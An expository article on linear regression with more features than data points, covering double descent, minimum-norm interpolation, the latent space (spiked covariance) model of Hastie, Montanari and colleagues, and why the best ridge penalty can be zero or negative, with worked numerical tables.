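# The latent space (spiked covariance) model of linear regression and what it shows about generalisation in high dimensions

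## Regression with more features than data: what was known by 2019

Linear regression predicts one quantity, the response, as a weighted sum of other quantities, the features. Textbooks mostly treat the case of many data points and few features. Around 2018, statisticians and machine learning researchers began to study the opposite case closely, because large neural networks have more adjustable weights than training examples and still often predict well. One of the simplest settings that reproduces this behaviour is the latent space model, in which many features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables and the response depends only on those hidden variables. The features then have a spiked covariance matrix, meaning that they vary much more in a few directions than in all the others. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues,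 2019) introduced the model and used it to answer a question that simpler models had left open. This section describes those simpler models first.

### Least squares, ridge and the shortest interpolator

Take n data points, each with a vector x of p features and a response y. The standard linear model is

y = xᵀβ + ε,

where β holds the p true coefficients, which the analyst does not know, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Write X for the matrix whose n rows are the feature vectors. The overparameterisation ratio γ = p/n compares the number of features with the number of data points.

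A least squares fit is a coefficient vector b that minimises the sum of squared differences between responses and predictions. When the number of features p is less than the number of data points n, there is normally one such vector. When p exceeds n, there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many vectors interpolate the data, meaning they reproduce every training response exactly. These interpolators can make very different predictions at a new point, so the analyst needs a further rule for choosing between them.

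Ridge regression supplies a rule by charging for long coefficient vectors. It minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖ is the Euclidean length of b and the penalty λ is a positive number. For every λ above zero there is exactly one solution. As λ shrinks to zero and p exceeds n, that solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest of all the coefficient vectors that fit the data exactly. For p below n the same limit gives ordinary least squares, so a single estimator covers both regimes.

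Suppose there is one data point, with features (1, 2) and response 5. Any coefficients with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), which has length 5, and (3, 1), which has length about 3.2. The shortest solution, called the minimum-norm interpolator, is (1, 2), with length about 2.2. It points in the same direction as the feature vector. In general, the minimum-norm interpolator is a weighted sum of the training feature vectors.

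Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, reaches this solution without any penalty. It repeatedly moves the coefficients a small step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. For least squares, each step adds a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xb), which is a weighted sum of the training feature vectors. Coefficients that start at zero therefore stay in the span of those vectors, which in the example above is the line through the origin and (1, 2). With a small enough step size, gradient descent converges to a least-squares solution, and only one lies in that span. Any other interpolator differs from it by a vector perpendicular to every training feature vector, which adds length without changing the fitted values.

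### Excess risk, bias and variance

Even predictions made with the true coefficient vector β have an average squared error of σ² on new data, because of the noise. The excess risk of a fitted vector β̂ is its expected squared error beyond σ², which equals the expected value of (xᵀβ̂ − xᵀβ)² for a new data point x. A natural baseline is the null risk, the excess risk of setting every coefficient to zero. A fit with excess risk above the null risk predicts worse on average than always predicting zero.

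For p above n the minimum-norm interpolator is β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Substituting the linear model for y gives

β̂ = Pβ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where P projects a vector onto the span of the training feature vectors. The estimate goes wrong in two ways. The component of β perpendicular to every training point has no influence on any training response, so the data contain no information about it, and the minimum-norm rule sets it to zero. This lost component produces the bias. The second term is training noise that the fit has turned into coefficients, and it produces the variance. When p is below n the training points normally span every direction, Pβ equals β, and the bias disappears.

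This split into bias and variance holds the training features fixed and averages over the noise. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) also averages over the features, which moves part of the bias into the variance without changing their total.

### Covariance matrices and spikes

How much a given error in β̂ increases the prediction error depends on how the features vary. Their covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features off it. With two features, the data form a cloud of points in the plane. The cloud is round if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and it is an ellipse tilted along the diagonal if they rise and fall together. The eigenvectors of Σ point along the ellipse's axes, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its axis. For instance, if both features have variance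 5.5 and their covariance is 4.5, the eigenvalue is 10 along the line where the features are equal and 1 perpendicular to it.

The same holds with p features and p axes. The excess risk equals (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β), which is the sum over the axes of the squared error along each axis times that axis's eigenvalue. An error along a long axis of the cloud therefore adds more to the risk than an equal error along a short one.

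A spiked covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity plus a low-rank matrix, so a few of its eigenvalues are large and the rest are equal. The ellipse above is a two-dimensional example, with one spike of 10 over a background of 1. In 500 dimensions, the cloud would be a ball stretched along one or a few directions. The name comes from Johnstone's *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis* (2001). One of his examples was 162 recordings of a single speech sound by about 50 men, with each recording reduced to 256 numbers. Three eigenvalues of the sample covariance stood far above the rest. Sample eigenvalues spread out even when the true ones are all equal, and this spread can hide a weak spike. To test whether the fourth eigenvalue was also real, Johnstone compared it with the largest eigenvalue that pure noise would produce. The fourth was 3447, against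 a 99th percentile of about 1768 for noise, and the test found real structure down to the twelfth.

### The puzzle of double descent

In the classical account, a model with too few parameters cannot represent the pattern in the data, while one with too many also fits chance patterns in the sample, so test error follows a U-shaped curve as parameters are added. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, followed the curve past the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model first fits the training data exactly. In one experiment they took 10,000 images of handwritten digits and ran minimum-norm least squares on a growing number of random nonlinear functions of the pixels. Test error fell and rose in the usual U, peaked at 10,000 functions, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then fell below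 the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent, and also found it in small neural networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees.

Their explanation is based on the length of the coefficient vector. At the threshold, essentially only one solution fits the data, and it may be long and erratic. Each added function enlarges the set of solutions, so the shortest one can be shorter. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the fit with 40 random functions had a (scaled) coefficient length of about 695, while the fit with 4,000 had a length of about 159 and looked smoother.

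Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, traced the peak in error to 1989, when Vallet and co-workers found it in experiments with minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data. A year later Opper and co-workers proved, for particular settings, that the error falls as one moves away from the peak. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 work went well beyond this, since it covered neural networks and forests.

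In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They suggest that ordinary regularisation, such as early stopping, removes it. Whatever happens at the threshold, a model with far more parameters than data can still have the lowest error of all. This is the more important half of the puzzle, and the classical account does not explain it.

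### The exact risk for isotropic features

In 2019 several groups worked out the curve for linear regression. The easiest case has isotropic features, meaning that Σ is the identity matrix and the cloud of data is round in every direction. Write r² for the squared length of β, which in this case is also the null risk. Let n and p grow together with their ratio fixed at γ. Hastie and colleagues show that the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution then settles to

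σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

The results require independent features with slightly more than four finite moments, but the features need not be normally distributed. Simulations with only 200 data points already lie close to the theoretical curve.

When γ < 1, the risk is all variance. Each added feature adds one more coefficient to estimate from the same noisy responses, and the variance grows without limit as p approaches n. The variance is the same for any covariance matrix whose eigenvalues are bounded away from zero, so the shape of the covariance can affect the least-squares risk only when p exceeds n.

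When γ > 1, the term r²(1 − 1/γ) is the bias. The n training points span an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional feature space. With isotropic features this subspace is randomly oriented, so on average it contains a fraction n/p = 1/γ of the squared length of any fixed vector. The remaining fraction of β's squared length, 1 − 1/γ, belongs to the component of β that the data do not determine.

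The term σ²/(γ − 1) is the variance. It equals σ² times F, the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, and Nakkiran derives its value quickly. The component of a new feature vector outside the span of the old ones has expected squared length p − n, and adding the new data point raises F by about (1 + F)/(p − n). With v = n/p, this becomes the differential equation dF/dv = (1 + F)/(1 − v). Its solution with F = 0 at v = 0 is F = v/(1 − v), or 1/(γ − 1).

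The same argument accounts for the peak. When n is close to p, a new data point lies almost entirely within the span of the others, so its component in a new direction is small. Fitting its noisy response exactly then requires very large coefficients in that direction. In an example from Johnstone's paper, one random draw of ten data points with ten isotropic features had a largest sample eigenvalue about a thousand times the smallest, though the true eigenvalues were equal. *Double Descent Demystified*, on ICLR Blogposts, tests this account by writing the error on a new point as a sum over directions. Each term is a product of three factors: the reciprocal of the training data's spread in that direction, the new point's extent along it, and the part of the training responses that even the best linear fit misses. In regressions on three real data sets and one synthetic one, removing any single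 factor shrank or eliminated the peak. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the threshold to the critical point of a phase transition, marked by the diverging variance.

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the signal is five times as strong as the noise and the null risk is 5.

| γ = p/n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
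| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The risk descends a second time once γ passes 1. It is very large just above γ = 1, drops below the null risk of 5 at γ = 1.25, and reaches a local minimum of about 3.47 near γ = 1.8. It then climbs back towards 5 as γ grows, because the bias rises faster than the variance shrinks. For large γ, the fitted coefficients are so small that the predictions are close to zero. Any γ below about 0.78 gives a smaller risk than this local minimum, and the risk is lowest as γ goes to zero. When the signal is weaker, with r² no greater than σ², the risk above γ = 1 is always greater than the null risk and decreases towards it.

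So the isotropic model reproduces the peak but not the good performance at large γ that made double descent interesting. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the return to the null risk is specific to this model and estimator, and that deep networks can exploit input structure that isotropic features lack.

The curve is easier to interpret with p fixed and n changing, which is how Nakkiran uses it. If r² stays fixed while p grows, each value of γ is a different problem, with the same amount of signal spread over more features, so the curve does not show the effect of adding features to a model of one fixed phenomenon. In Nakkiran's example, p is 1,000, r² is 1 and σ is 0.1. The formula gives an excess risk of 0.19 with 900 data points and 1.00, the null risk, with 990, so adding 90 data points makes the excess risk about five times larger.

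### The first repair: features left out of the model

Studying what happens when an analyst adds features requires a response that depends on more features than the model contains. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) took a response that depends on D isotropic normal features and fitted it on only p of them. Their formula for the test error is exact for finite n and p. In their illustration, D is 100, n is 40, the coefficient vector β has squared length 1, the noise variance σ² is 0.04, and the p features are selected at random. The total test error, including noise, is 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20, infinite with 39 to 41, and 1.57 with 60. It is lowest, at 0.67, when the model includes all 100 features.

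However, the full model beats smaller models whose features are chosen at random. If the analyst can instead add features in order of importance, and the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j², the same formula gives an error of about 0.12 with the best 14 features, compared with 0.67 for the full model. Belkin and colleagues use random selection to represent problems with many features that are individually too weak to choose between, and ordered selection to represent scientific work with carefully chosen variables.

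Hastie and colleagues treat the same idea in the limit of large n and p. Let r² now be the strength of the whole signal and κ the fraction of it that the observed features carry. Since the features are independent, the unobserved ones behave exactly like extra noise of variance r²(1 − κ). For γ > 1 the risk becomes

r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + (r²(1 − κ) + σ²)/(γ − 1).

The first term is the approximation error, the loss from not having the remaining features. It must be included because otherwise the standard of comparison would change with p. The other two terms are the earlier bias and variance with the new signal and noise strengths. Adding a feature now has a benefit, because it raises κ, which lowers the approximation error and the effective noise.

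The outcome depends on how fast κ rises with γ. Hastie and colleagues let the missing fraction 1 − κ fall as (1 + γ)⁻ᵃ, and one of their plotted curves has a = 1.5 and r² = 5σ². With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the risk is 6.44 at γ = 0.5, worse than predicting zero, and it stays above about 4.9 for all γ below 1. Beyond the threshold, the risk is 4.94 at γ = 2 and reaches its lowest value, about 4.33, near γ = 3.5. The global minimum is therefore in the overparameterised regime, which cannot happen in the isotropic model without missing features.

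The gain is modest, 13 per cent below the null risk, and the risk then rises to 4.64 at γ = 10 and tends to 5 again as γ grows. By γ = 10 the observed features already carry 97 per cent of the signal, so further features add almost no signal, but each still adds a dimension. The training points span n directions out of p, and because the features are isotropic, no direction is more likely than another to contain the signal. The data therefore determine a fraction n/p of β whatever the value of κ, and this fraction goes to zero as γ grows, whatever the decay rate.

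The rise comes from assuming that the observed features carry no information about the unobserved ones and that the signal has no preferred direction. The latent space model makes neither assumption.

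## The latent space model and its exact test error, 2020 to 2022

In the latent space model, the p features are noisy measurements of d hidden quantities, and the response depends on the features only through those quantities. With d = 1, the features could be readings from p thermometers in one room, each showing the true temperature plus its own random error. The response could be the power that the heating draws, if that depends only on the true temperature. The thermometers all measure the same temperature, but each extra one makes their average more reliable. In the isotropic model, by contrast, each feature carries a separate part of the signal.

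### Building the model

Each data point starts from a latent vector z of d independent standard normal variables, which the analyst never observes. The analyst sees p features and one response,

x = Wz + u,

y = θᵀz + ξ.

The matrix W has p rows and d columns and is the same for every data point. Feature j equals w_jᵀz plus noise u_j, where w_j is row j of W. The p noise terms are independent normal variables with variance 1. Statisticians call this description of the features a factor model. The response noise ξ is also independent and normal, with variance σ_ξ², so the response has variance r² + σ_ξ² if θ has length r. Hastie and colleagues assume that there are at least as many features as latent variables.

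In the thermometer example, d is 1 and W is a single column of ones, if temperature has mean zero and variance 1 in the chosen units.

Since p is going to vary, the model needs a rule for how W changes with it. Hastie and colleagues require

WᵀW = (pμ/d) I_d,

where μ is a positive constant. The columns of W are then perpendicular to each other and have the same squared length, pμ/d, so no latent variable is easier to detect than another. The rule also controls the quality of the features. The latent part of feature j has variance ‖w_j‖² and its noise has variance 1, so ‖w_j‖² is the signal-to-noise ratio of that feature. The squared row lengths add up to the same total as the squared column lengths, which is d × pμ/d = pμ. Averaged over the p features, the ratio is therefore μ, whatever p is. With μ = 1 a typical feature is half latent signal and half noise, and features that the analyst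 adds later are neither better nor worse than the first ones.

The latent and noise parts of x are independent, so their covariances add:

Σ = I + WWᵀ.

This is a spiked covariance matrix. The features have variance 1 + pμ/d, or 1 + μ/ψ with ψ = d/p, along the d directions spanned by the columns of W, and variance 1 in the remaining p − d directions. The spike μp/d grows in proportion to p, even though the signal-to-noise ratio of a single feature stays constant, because every new feature adds to the variance along the same d directions. With 20 latent variables and μ = 1, the large eigenvalue is 11 for 200 features and 201 for 4,000.

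A spike this large does not require any two features to be strongly correlated. If the rows of W point in random directions, two features in this example typically have a correlation of about 0.11 in absolute value. The eigenvalue of 201 comes from millions of these weak correlations, which all arise from the same 20 latent variables.

### The same data as an ordinary regression

The analyst regresses y on x without knowing z. To apply the theory of linear regression, we have to rewrite the model as y = xᵀβ + ε, with ε independent of x. This is possible because x and y are jointly normal with mean zero, so their covariances determine their joint distribution. We only need to choose β and the variance σ² of ε so that all the covariances match.

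The covariance of x with y is Wθ in the latent space model and Σβ in the ordinary one, which gives β = Σ⁻¹Wθ. The identity (I + WWᵀ)W = W(I + WᵀW) turns this into

β = W(I + WᵀW)⁻¹θ = Wθ/(1 + μ/ψ).

The variance of y is r² + σ_ξ² in the latent space model and βᵀΣβ + σ² in the ordinary one. Since Σβ = Wθ, the first term of the latter is βᵀWθ = r²(μ/ψ)/(1 + μ/ψ). Subtracting leaves

σ² = σ_ξ² + r²/(1 + μ/ψ).

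For the thermometers with r = 1 and no response noise, every coefficient is 1/(1 + p), so the best prediction is the sum of the readings divided by p + 1. Its error variance is also 1/(1 + p), which is 0.1 for nine thermometers.

The second part of σ² comes from the uncertainty about z that remains once the features x are known. It is present even when ξ is absent and the latent variables determine the response exactly. In a regression on x, this uncertainty is indistinguishable from random noise in the response, and it shrinks as the number of features grows.

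The vector β is a multiple of Wθ, and multiplying Wθ by WWᵀ only rescales it by μ/ψ. So β lies entirely in the top eigenspace of Σ, and the alignment between coefficients and high-variance directions is complete. Its squared length is r²(μ/ψ)/(1 + μ/ψ)², which for large p is close to r²d/(μp). For d = 20, r = 1, μ = 1 and σ_ξ = 0:

| Features p | Large eigenvalue | Squared length of β | Variance of y that x explains | σ² |
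|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 11 | 0.083 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 800 | 41 | 0.024 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| 4,000 | 201 | 0.0050 | 0.995 | 0.0050 |

As p grows, the coefficient vector gets shorter while explaining more of the response, because the signal is spread over many features and each needs only a small coefficient. Choosing the shortest interpolating vector therefore suits this model. In the isotropic model, the squared length of β stayed at r² as p grew, and the shortest interpolator became an increasingly poor estimate of β.

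The two descriptions are identical when z and u are normal. Hastie and colleagues remark that their proof carries over almost unchanged when the entries of z and u are independent but not normal, provided their moments are suitably bounded.

### A late addition to the paper

Hastie and colleagues circulated versions of the paper in 2019 and added the latent space model in the fifth version, dated 7 December 2020, with μ fixed at 1. The final version, published in the *Annals of Statistics* in April 2022, allows any positive μ.

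The theory in the earlier versions could not have handled the model. It covered general covariance matrices, but only for a coefficient vector with a random direction, which excludes alignment from the start. One of its examples shows what this omission costs. In it, every pair of features has the same correlation ρ, and the limiting excess risk for γ > 1 is

r²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

Apart from a rescaling, the thermometers have this covariance matrix, with ρ = 1/2. Yet the risk formula is the isotropic one with a weaker signal. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the risk is 2.25 at γ = 2 and 2.36 at γ = 10, and it climbs towards 2.5 as γ increases further. A spike that grows with p makes large γ favourable only if the coefficients also point along the spike.

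In 2020 two other groups (Wu and Xu; Richards and co-workers) extended the formula to coefficient vectors aligned with the covariance. The December 2020 version contains a similar theorem with explicit error bounds for finite n and p, illustrated mainly by the latent space model.

### The effective penalty

The minimum-norm interpolator uses no penalty, but its test error equals that of a simpler estimator that does. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives the clearest statement of this result, for ridge regression with any penalty λ.

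Let s₁, …, s_p be the eigenvalues of Σ, and let b₁, …, b_p be the components of β along the corresponding axes. For a positive number λ*, the effective penalty, define the retained share of axis i as

f_i = s_i/(s_i + λ*).

It lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for axes along which the features vary more. The effective penalty is the number that solves

f₁ + … + f_p = n(1 − λ/λ*).

For the minimum-norm interpolator, λ is zero and the retained shares must add up to n. Their sum is close to p when λ* is close to zero, and it falls steadily to zero as λ* grows. If p exceeds n, exactly one positive λ* therefore makes the shares add up to n, and axes with higher variance keep larger shares. If p is at most n, λ* is zero and every axis keeps its full share.

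Now consider a simpler problem, in which the analyst knows Σ and observes the signal along each axis once, with some noise. Ridge regression with penalty λ* multiplies each observation by f_i. Two errors result. The shrinkage loses part of the signal, and the squared loss is

B₀ = (1 − f₁)²s₁b₁² + … + (1 − f_p)²s_pb_p².

The noise that survives the shrinkage is proportional to D = f₁² + … + f_p².

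It remains to fix the noise level of the simpler problem, and here the argument becomes circular in a useful way. The appropriate noise variance on each axis is not σ²/n but T/n, where T is the total test error of the original fit. One way to understand this is that a training point is, before it enters the fit, a new point like any other, and the fit to the other data misses its response by an error of variance T. The total test error then satisfies

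T = σ² + B₀ + T·D/n,

and solving for it gives

T = (σ² + B₀)/(1 − D/n).

The excess risk is T − σ². It splits into a bias of B₀/(1 − D/n) and a variance of σ²D/(n − D).

In the isotropic case, the formulas give the same bias, r²(1 − 1/γ), and variance, σ²/(γ − 1), that Hastie and colleagues had found directly. All eigenvalues are 1, so the shares are all equal and each must be n/p = 1/γ. Then D/n is also 1/γ, B₀ is r²(1 − 1/γ)², and the effective penalty is γ − 1.

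Misiakiewicz and Montanari call the appearance of a positive λ* at λ = 0 self-induced regularisation. The noisy features cause it. When there are more features than data points, the interpolator behaves like a shrinkage estimator that uses the true covariance.

These formulas are approximations whose error vanishes as n grows. At zero penalty, Hastie and colleagues' theorem requires eigenvalues between fixed positive bounds and a ratio p/n that stays away from 1. It bounds the error in the variance by a constant times n^(−1/7), and the error in the bias by the same quantity times the squared length of β. For n = 400, n^(−1/7) is about 0.42, far larger than the risks the model predicts, so the theorem guarantees little at that sample size. Hastie and colleagues expect the true error to be of order n^(−1/2), and they prove nearly that rate for ridge regression with a positive penalty.

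### Two eigenvalues

In the latent space model the covariance has only two distinct eigenvalues, so the calculation reduces to a quadratic equation. Write s = 1 + μ/ψ for the large eigenvalue, f = s/(s + λ*) for the retained share of each of the d latent directions, and g = 1/(1 + λ*) for the share of each of the p − d pure noise directions. At zero penalty and p > n, the effective penalty solves

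d·f + (p − d)·g = n,

which is the same as

nλ*² + [n(1 + s) − ds − p + d]λ* − s(p − n) = 0.

The other quantities follow at once:

D = d·f² + (p − d)·g²,

B₀ = (1 − f)² r²(μ/ψ)/(1 + μ/ψ).

Only the latent directions enter B₀, because β has no component along the others.

In the theorem, n, p and d go to infinity together, with p/n tending to γ and d/p to ψ. The number of latent variables d thus grows in proportion to the sample size n, with n/d tending to 1/(γψ). Statements about very large γ describe what happens when γ grows after this limit is taken.

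The original paper contains some misprints. Both the December 2020 version and the published one state the result for ψ in (1, ∞). There would then be more latent variables than features, so WᵀW could not be a multiple of the identity, since its rank is at most p. The noise directions would also have a negative weight, 1 − ψ. The correct range is (0, 1), as in Misiakiewicz and Montanari. The 2020 version also omits a factor from its general variance formula. The published version restores that factor but drops μ from the large eigenvalue in one display, though not in the final result. Both versions express the answer through a constant c₀, equal to 1/(γλ*), in place of the effective penalty.

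### The curve for twenty data points per latent variable

The main plots of Hastie and colleagues use n/d = 20, r = 1, μ = 1 and σ_ξ = 0. With d = 20, for example, n would be 400. In this setting, predicting zero for every point gives a total test error of 1.

With 200 features, γ is 0.5 and the classical formula applies. The large eigenvalue is 11, so σ² is 1/11. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 1, so the excess risk is also 1/11, or 0.091. The total test error is 0.18.

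With 800 features, γ is 2 and the large eigenvalue is 41. After division by 400, the quadratic is λ*² + 38λ* − 41 = 0, whose positive solution is 1.05. The share is 0.975 for each latent direction and 0.488 for each noise direction. The shares sum to 400, with 19.5 from the 20 latent directions and 380.5 from the 780 noise directions. The sum of the squared shares, D, is about 205, so the total test error is (0.0244 + 0.0006)/(1 − 0.512) = 0.051 and the excess risk is 0.027.

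With 4,000 features, the large eigenvalue is 201 and the effective penalty rises to 9.45. The latent directions keep 0.955 of their signal, while each noise direction keeps less than a tenth. The excess risk is now 0.0031 and the total test error is 0.0081.

| γ = p/n | p | σ² | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Total test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.53 |
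| 0.5 | 200 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.18 |
| 1.1 | 440 | 0.043 | 0.0002 | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.024 | 0.0012 | 0.0255 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0020 | 0.0029 | 0.0050 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0023 | 0.0008 | 0.0031 | 0.0081 |
| limit | – | 0 | 0.0026 | 0 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |

The total test error follows the full double descent curve. Below the threshold it is 1/[(1 + 20γ)(1 − γ)], which has the classical U shape because too few features carry too little information about the latent variables, and too many make the coefficients hard to estimate. The U reaches its minimum of 0.181 at γ = 0.475. The error then diverges at γ = 1 and falls again. At γ = 1.3 it is 0.163, already below the minimum of the U, and it keeps falling as more features are added.

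The peak appears even though the response has no noise of its own. At γ = 1 the features leave a variance of 1/21 unexplained, and the least-squares fit magnifies this remainder without limit, as it would measurement error. In the formula, λ* goes to zero, all the shares go to 1, and D/n approaches 1.

As γ increases above the threshold, the bias rises, while the variance falls from 0.437 at γ = 1.1 to 0.0008 at γ = 10. The variance falls because the noise level σ² shrinks and because the fit passes on a smaller share of the noise. The ratio of variance to σ² is 1.05 at γ = 2 and 0.16 at γ = 10, not far from the isotropic values of 1 and 0.11.

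The bias rises slightly with γ because λ* grows a little faster than the large eigenvalue. Along the latent directions, the fit loses 2.5 per cent of the signal at γ = 2, 4.5 per cent at γ = 10 and 5 per cent in the limit, and the bias is roughly the square of that loss. At γ = 10, the bias is about a quarter of one per cent of the signal variance, compared with 90 per cent for isotropic features.

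Of the last two columns in the table, total test error is the one to trust when p varies, because excess risk only compares a fit with the best predictor from the same features. The excess risk is nearly the same with 20 features (0.026) as with 800 (0.027), but the best predictor from 20 features is poor, so the total test error is 0.53 with 20 features and 0.051 with 800.

Hastie and colleagues describe the excess risk as decreasing throughout γ > 1 for natural choices of the parameters, but it can also rise while the total test error falls. With two data points per latent variable instead of 20, the formula gives an excess risk that rises slightly from 0.195 at γ = 10 to 0.207 as γ → ∞, while the total test error falls from 0.243 to 0.207.

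### Why extra noisy features help

If the features had no noise, the problem would reduce to a regression on the d latent variables. With x = Wz exactly, a prediction xᵀb equals zᵀ(Wᵀb), so only the d numbers in Wᵀb matter. The columns of W are perpendicular and equally long, so the shortest b corresponds to the shortest vector of latent coefficients, and the minimum-norm fit on all p features would match the ordinary fit on the latent variables. With 400 data points and 20 unknowns, this is an easy classical problem however large p is.

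Noise makes this equivalence inexact, but its effect shrinks as p grows. An analyst who knew W could estimate the latent vector z by (d/μp)Wᵀx, which equals z plus an error of variance d/(μp) in each coordinate. That variance is 0.1 for 200 features and 0.005 for 4,000. The error shrinks because the estimate averages more noisy measurements, as in the thermometer example.

The minimum-norm interpolator gets much the same benefit as knowing W, without estimating it, through the inner products between data points. Its prediction at a new point x₀ is x₀ᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which depends on the features only through these inner products. For two different points x₀ and x_i, the inner product is the sum of a latent part, (μp/d)z₀ᵀz_i, and three terms that involve noise. With μ = 1, the latent part has a typical size of p/√d, and each noise term √p. For d = 20, these are about 179 and 28 at p = 800, and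 about 894 and 63 at p = 4,000. As p grows, the inner products between data points follow those of the hidden vectors more closely, and in the limit the fit becomes a ridge regression on the latent variables.

The noise directions also help the interpolator match all 400 training responses exactly, which it could not do with the 20 latent coefficients alone. At γ = 10 there are 3,980 noise directions, and they use 381 of the 400 units of the budget. A new data point has its own independent noise in those directions, so the coefficients that fit the training set there have little effect on its prediction. The noise directions contribute 36.5 to the sum D, compared with a sample size of 400, whereas at γ = 2 they contributed 186.

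Each added feature in this model therefore provides more information about the latent variables and another direction that can absorb the memorised noise. In the earlier model with missing features, a new feature also brought new signal, but that signal had no preferred direction, whereas here it stays in d directions as p grows.

### Noise in the response and the size of the sample

When the latent variables do not fully determine the response, the total test error cannot fall below σ_ξ², however many features there are. Suppose σ_ξ² is 0.25 and the other settings are as before. The lowest total error below the threshold is then 0.556, at γ = 0.25. A moderate excess of features is no longer enough to beat this, since the interpolator's error at γ = 2 is 0.563. A large excess still beats it, with an error of 0.298 at γ = 10 and 0.264 in the limit, close to the minimum of 0.25.

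With σ_ξ² = 1, noise makes up half of the response's variance. The interpolator at γ = 2 has a total error of 2.10, which is worse than the 2.0 from always predicting zero. At γ = 10 its error falls to 1.17, compared with 1.47 for the best fit with fewer features than data points. Interpolating noisy responses can therefore predict poorly just above the threshold and well far beyond it, with the same model and estimator.

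More data per latent variable lowers the excess risk at every γ above the threshold. Without response noise and at γ = 10, the formula gives an excess risk of 0.011 for n/d = 10, 0.0031 for n/d = 20 and 0.0009 for n/d = 40. In these comparisons p grows with n. If p stays fixed, more data can hurt, as Nakkiran showed for isotropic features. With 800 features and d = 20, the total test error is 0.051 at 400 data points, diverges as n approaches 800, and is 0.049 at 1,600 data points, about 5 per cent lower than at 400.

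### The simulations

Hastie and colleagues compared the formula with simulated data in two sets of runs, both with 20 latent variables, r = 1 and μ = 1. The first set has no response noise and uses several sample sizes. The second keeps n at 400 and varies the response noise. Each plotted point averages 100 repetitions, and the vertical axis shows excess risk, although the captions call it test error.

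Simulated averages and theoretical curves have the same shape in both sets. The risk peaks at γ = 1, falls steadily as γ increases further, and is lowest at the largest γ. Misiakiewicz and Montanari reproduce the first plot and stress that overparameterised fits beat underparameterised ones there. They attribute this to the latent space being easier to identify from more features.

The theorem lets the number of latent variables go to infinity with the sample size, but the predicted shape of the curve already holds in the simulations, which use only 20. The simulations cannot show whether real features behave like this, because their data come from the model itself. In these runs each latent variable is equally strong, the response depends on nothing outside the latent space, and a new feature is always as informative as the old ones. The steady fall in test error at large γ relies especially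 on the last assumption, because the spike would grow more slowly than p if later features had a lower signal-to-noise ratio than earlier ones.

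## Why the best penalty can be zero or negative, 2020 to 2026

Hoerl and Kennard, who established ridge regression, proved in 1970 that when there are fewer features than data points, some positive penalty always predicts better than no penalty. In the latent space model, this rule fails once the features far outnumber the data points. The noise in the features then shrinks the fit even without a penalty, and can shrink it too much.

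### Ridge regression in the latent space model

Hastie and colleagues plotted the ridge risk against γ for several penalties λ, with 20 data points per latent variable and no response noise. A positive penalty smooths out the peak at γ = 1. The risk falls steadily as features are added if the penalty is large enough, or if the best penalty is used at each γ. For every λ they tried, the risk is lowest when p is much larger than n. At large γ the best penalty in their plots is the smallest, λ → 0, and this remains true with response noise of standard deviation σ_ξ = 0.1.

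With isotropic features, by contrast, the best λ is σ²γ/r², which is positive whenever there is noise and grows with γ. In the isotropic model with missing features, the risk at the best penalty is lowest near γ = 1. An analyst who tunes the penalty should therefore stop adding features in that model when there are roughly as many features as data points, but should keep adding them in the latent space model.

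The formula for the total test error, T = (σ² + B₀)/(1 − D/n), helps to explain the difference. The explicit penalty λ enters it only through the effective penalty λ*. A higher λ* removes more of the signal, which raises B₀, and passes on less noise, which lowers D. One value of λ* gives the best balance. The noisy features already supply some effective penalty when λ is zero, and the best λ makes up the difference. For 400 data points, 20 latent variables, r = 1, μ = 1 and no response noise, the formula gives:

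| γ | λ* at λ = 0 | Best λ* | Best λ | Total test error at λ = 0 | Total test error at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.182 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.08 | infinite | 0.064 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 2.75 | 1.19 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.0149 | 0.0148 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 6.9 | −2.1 | 0.0081 | 0.0076 |

At γ = 2 the features provide too little shrinkage, and adding a penalty cuts the error by about a third. At γ = 5 they provide almost the right amount. At γ = 10 they provide too much, so the best λ is negative. The best λ changes sign near γ = 6.

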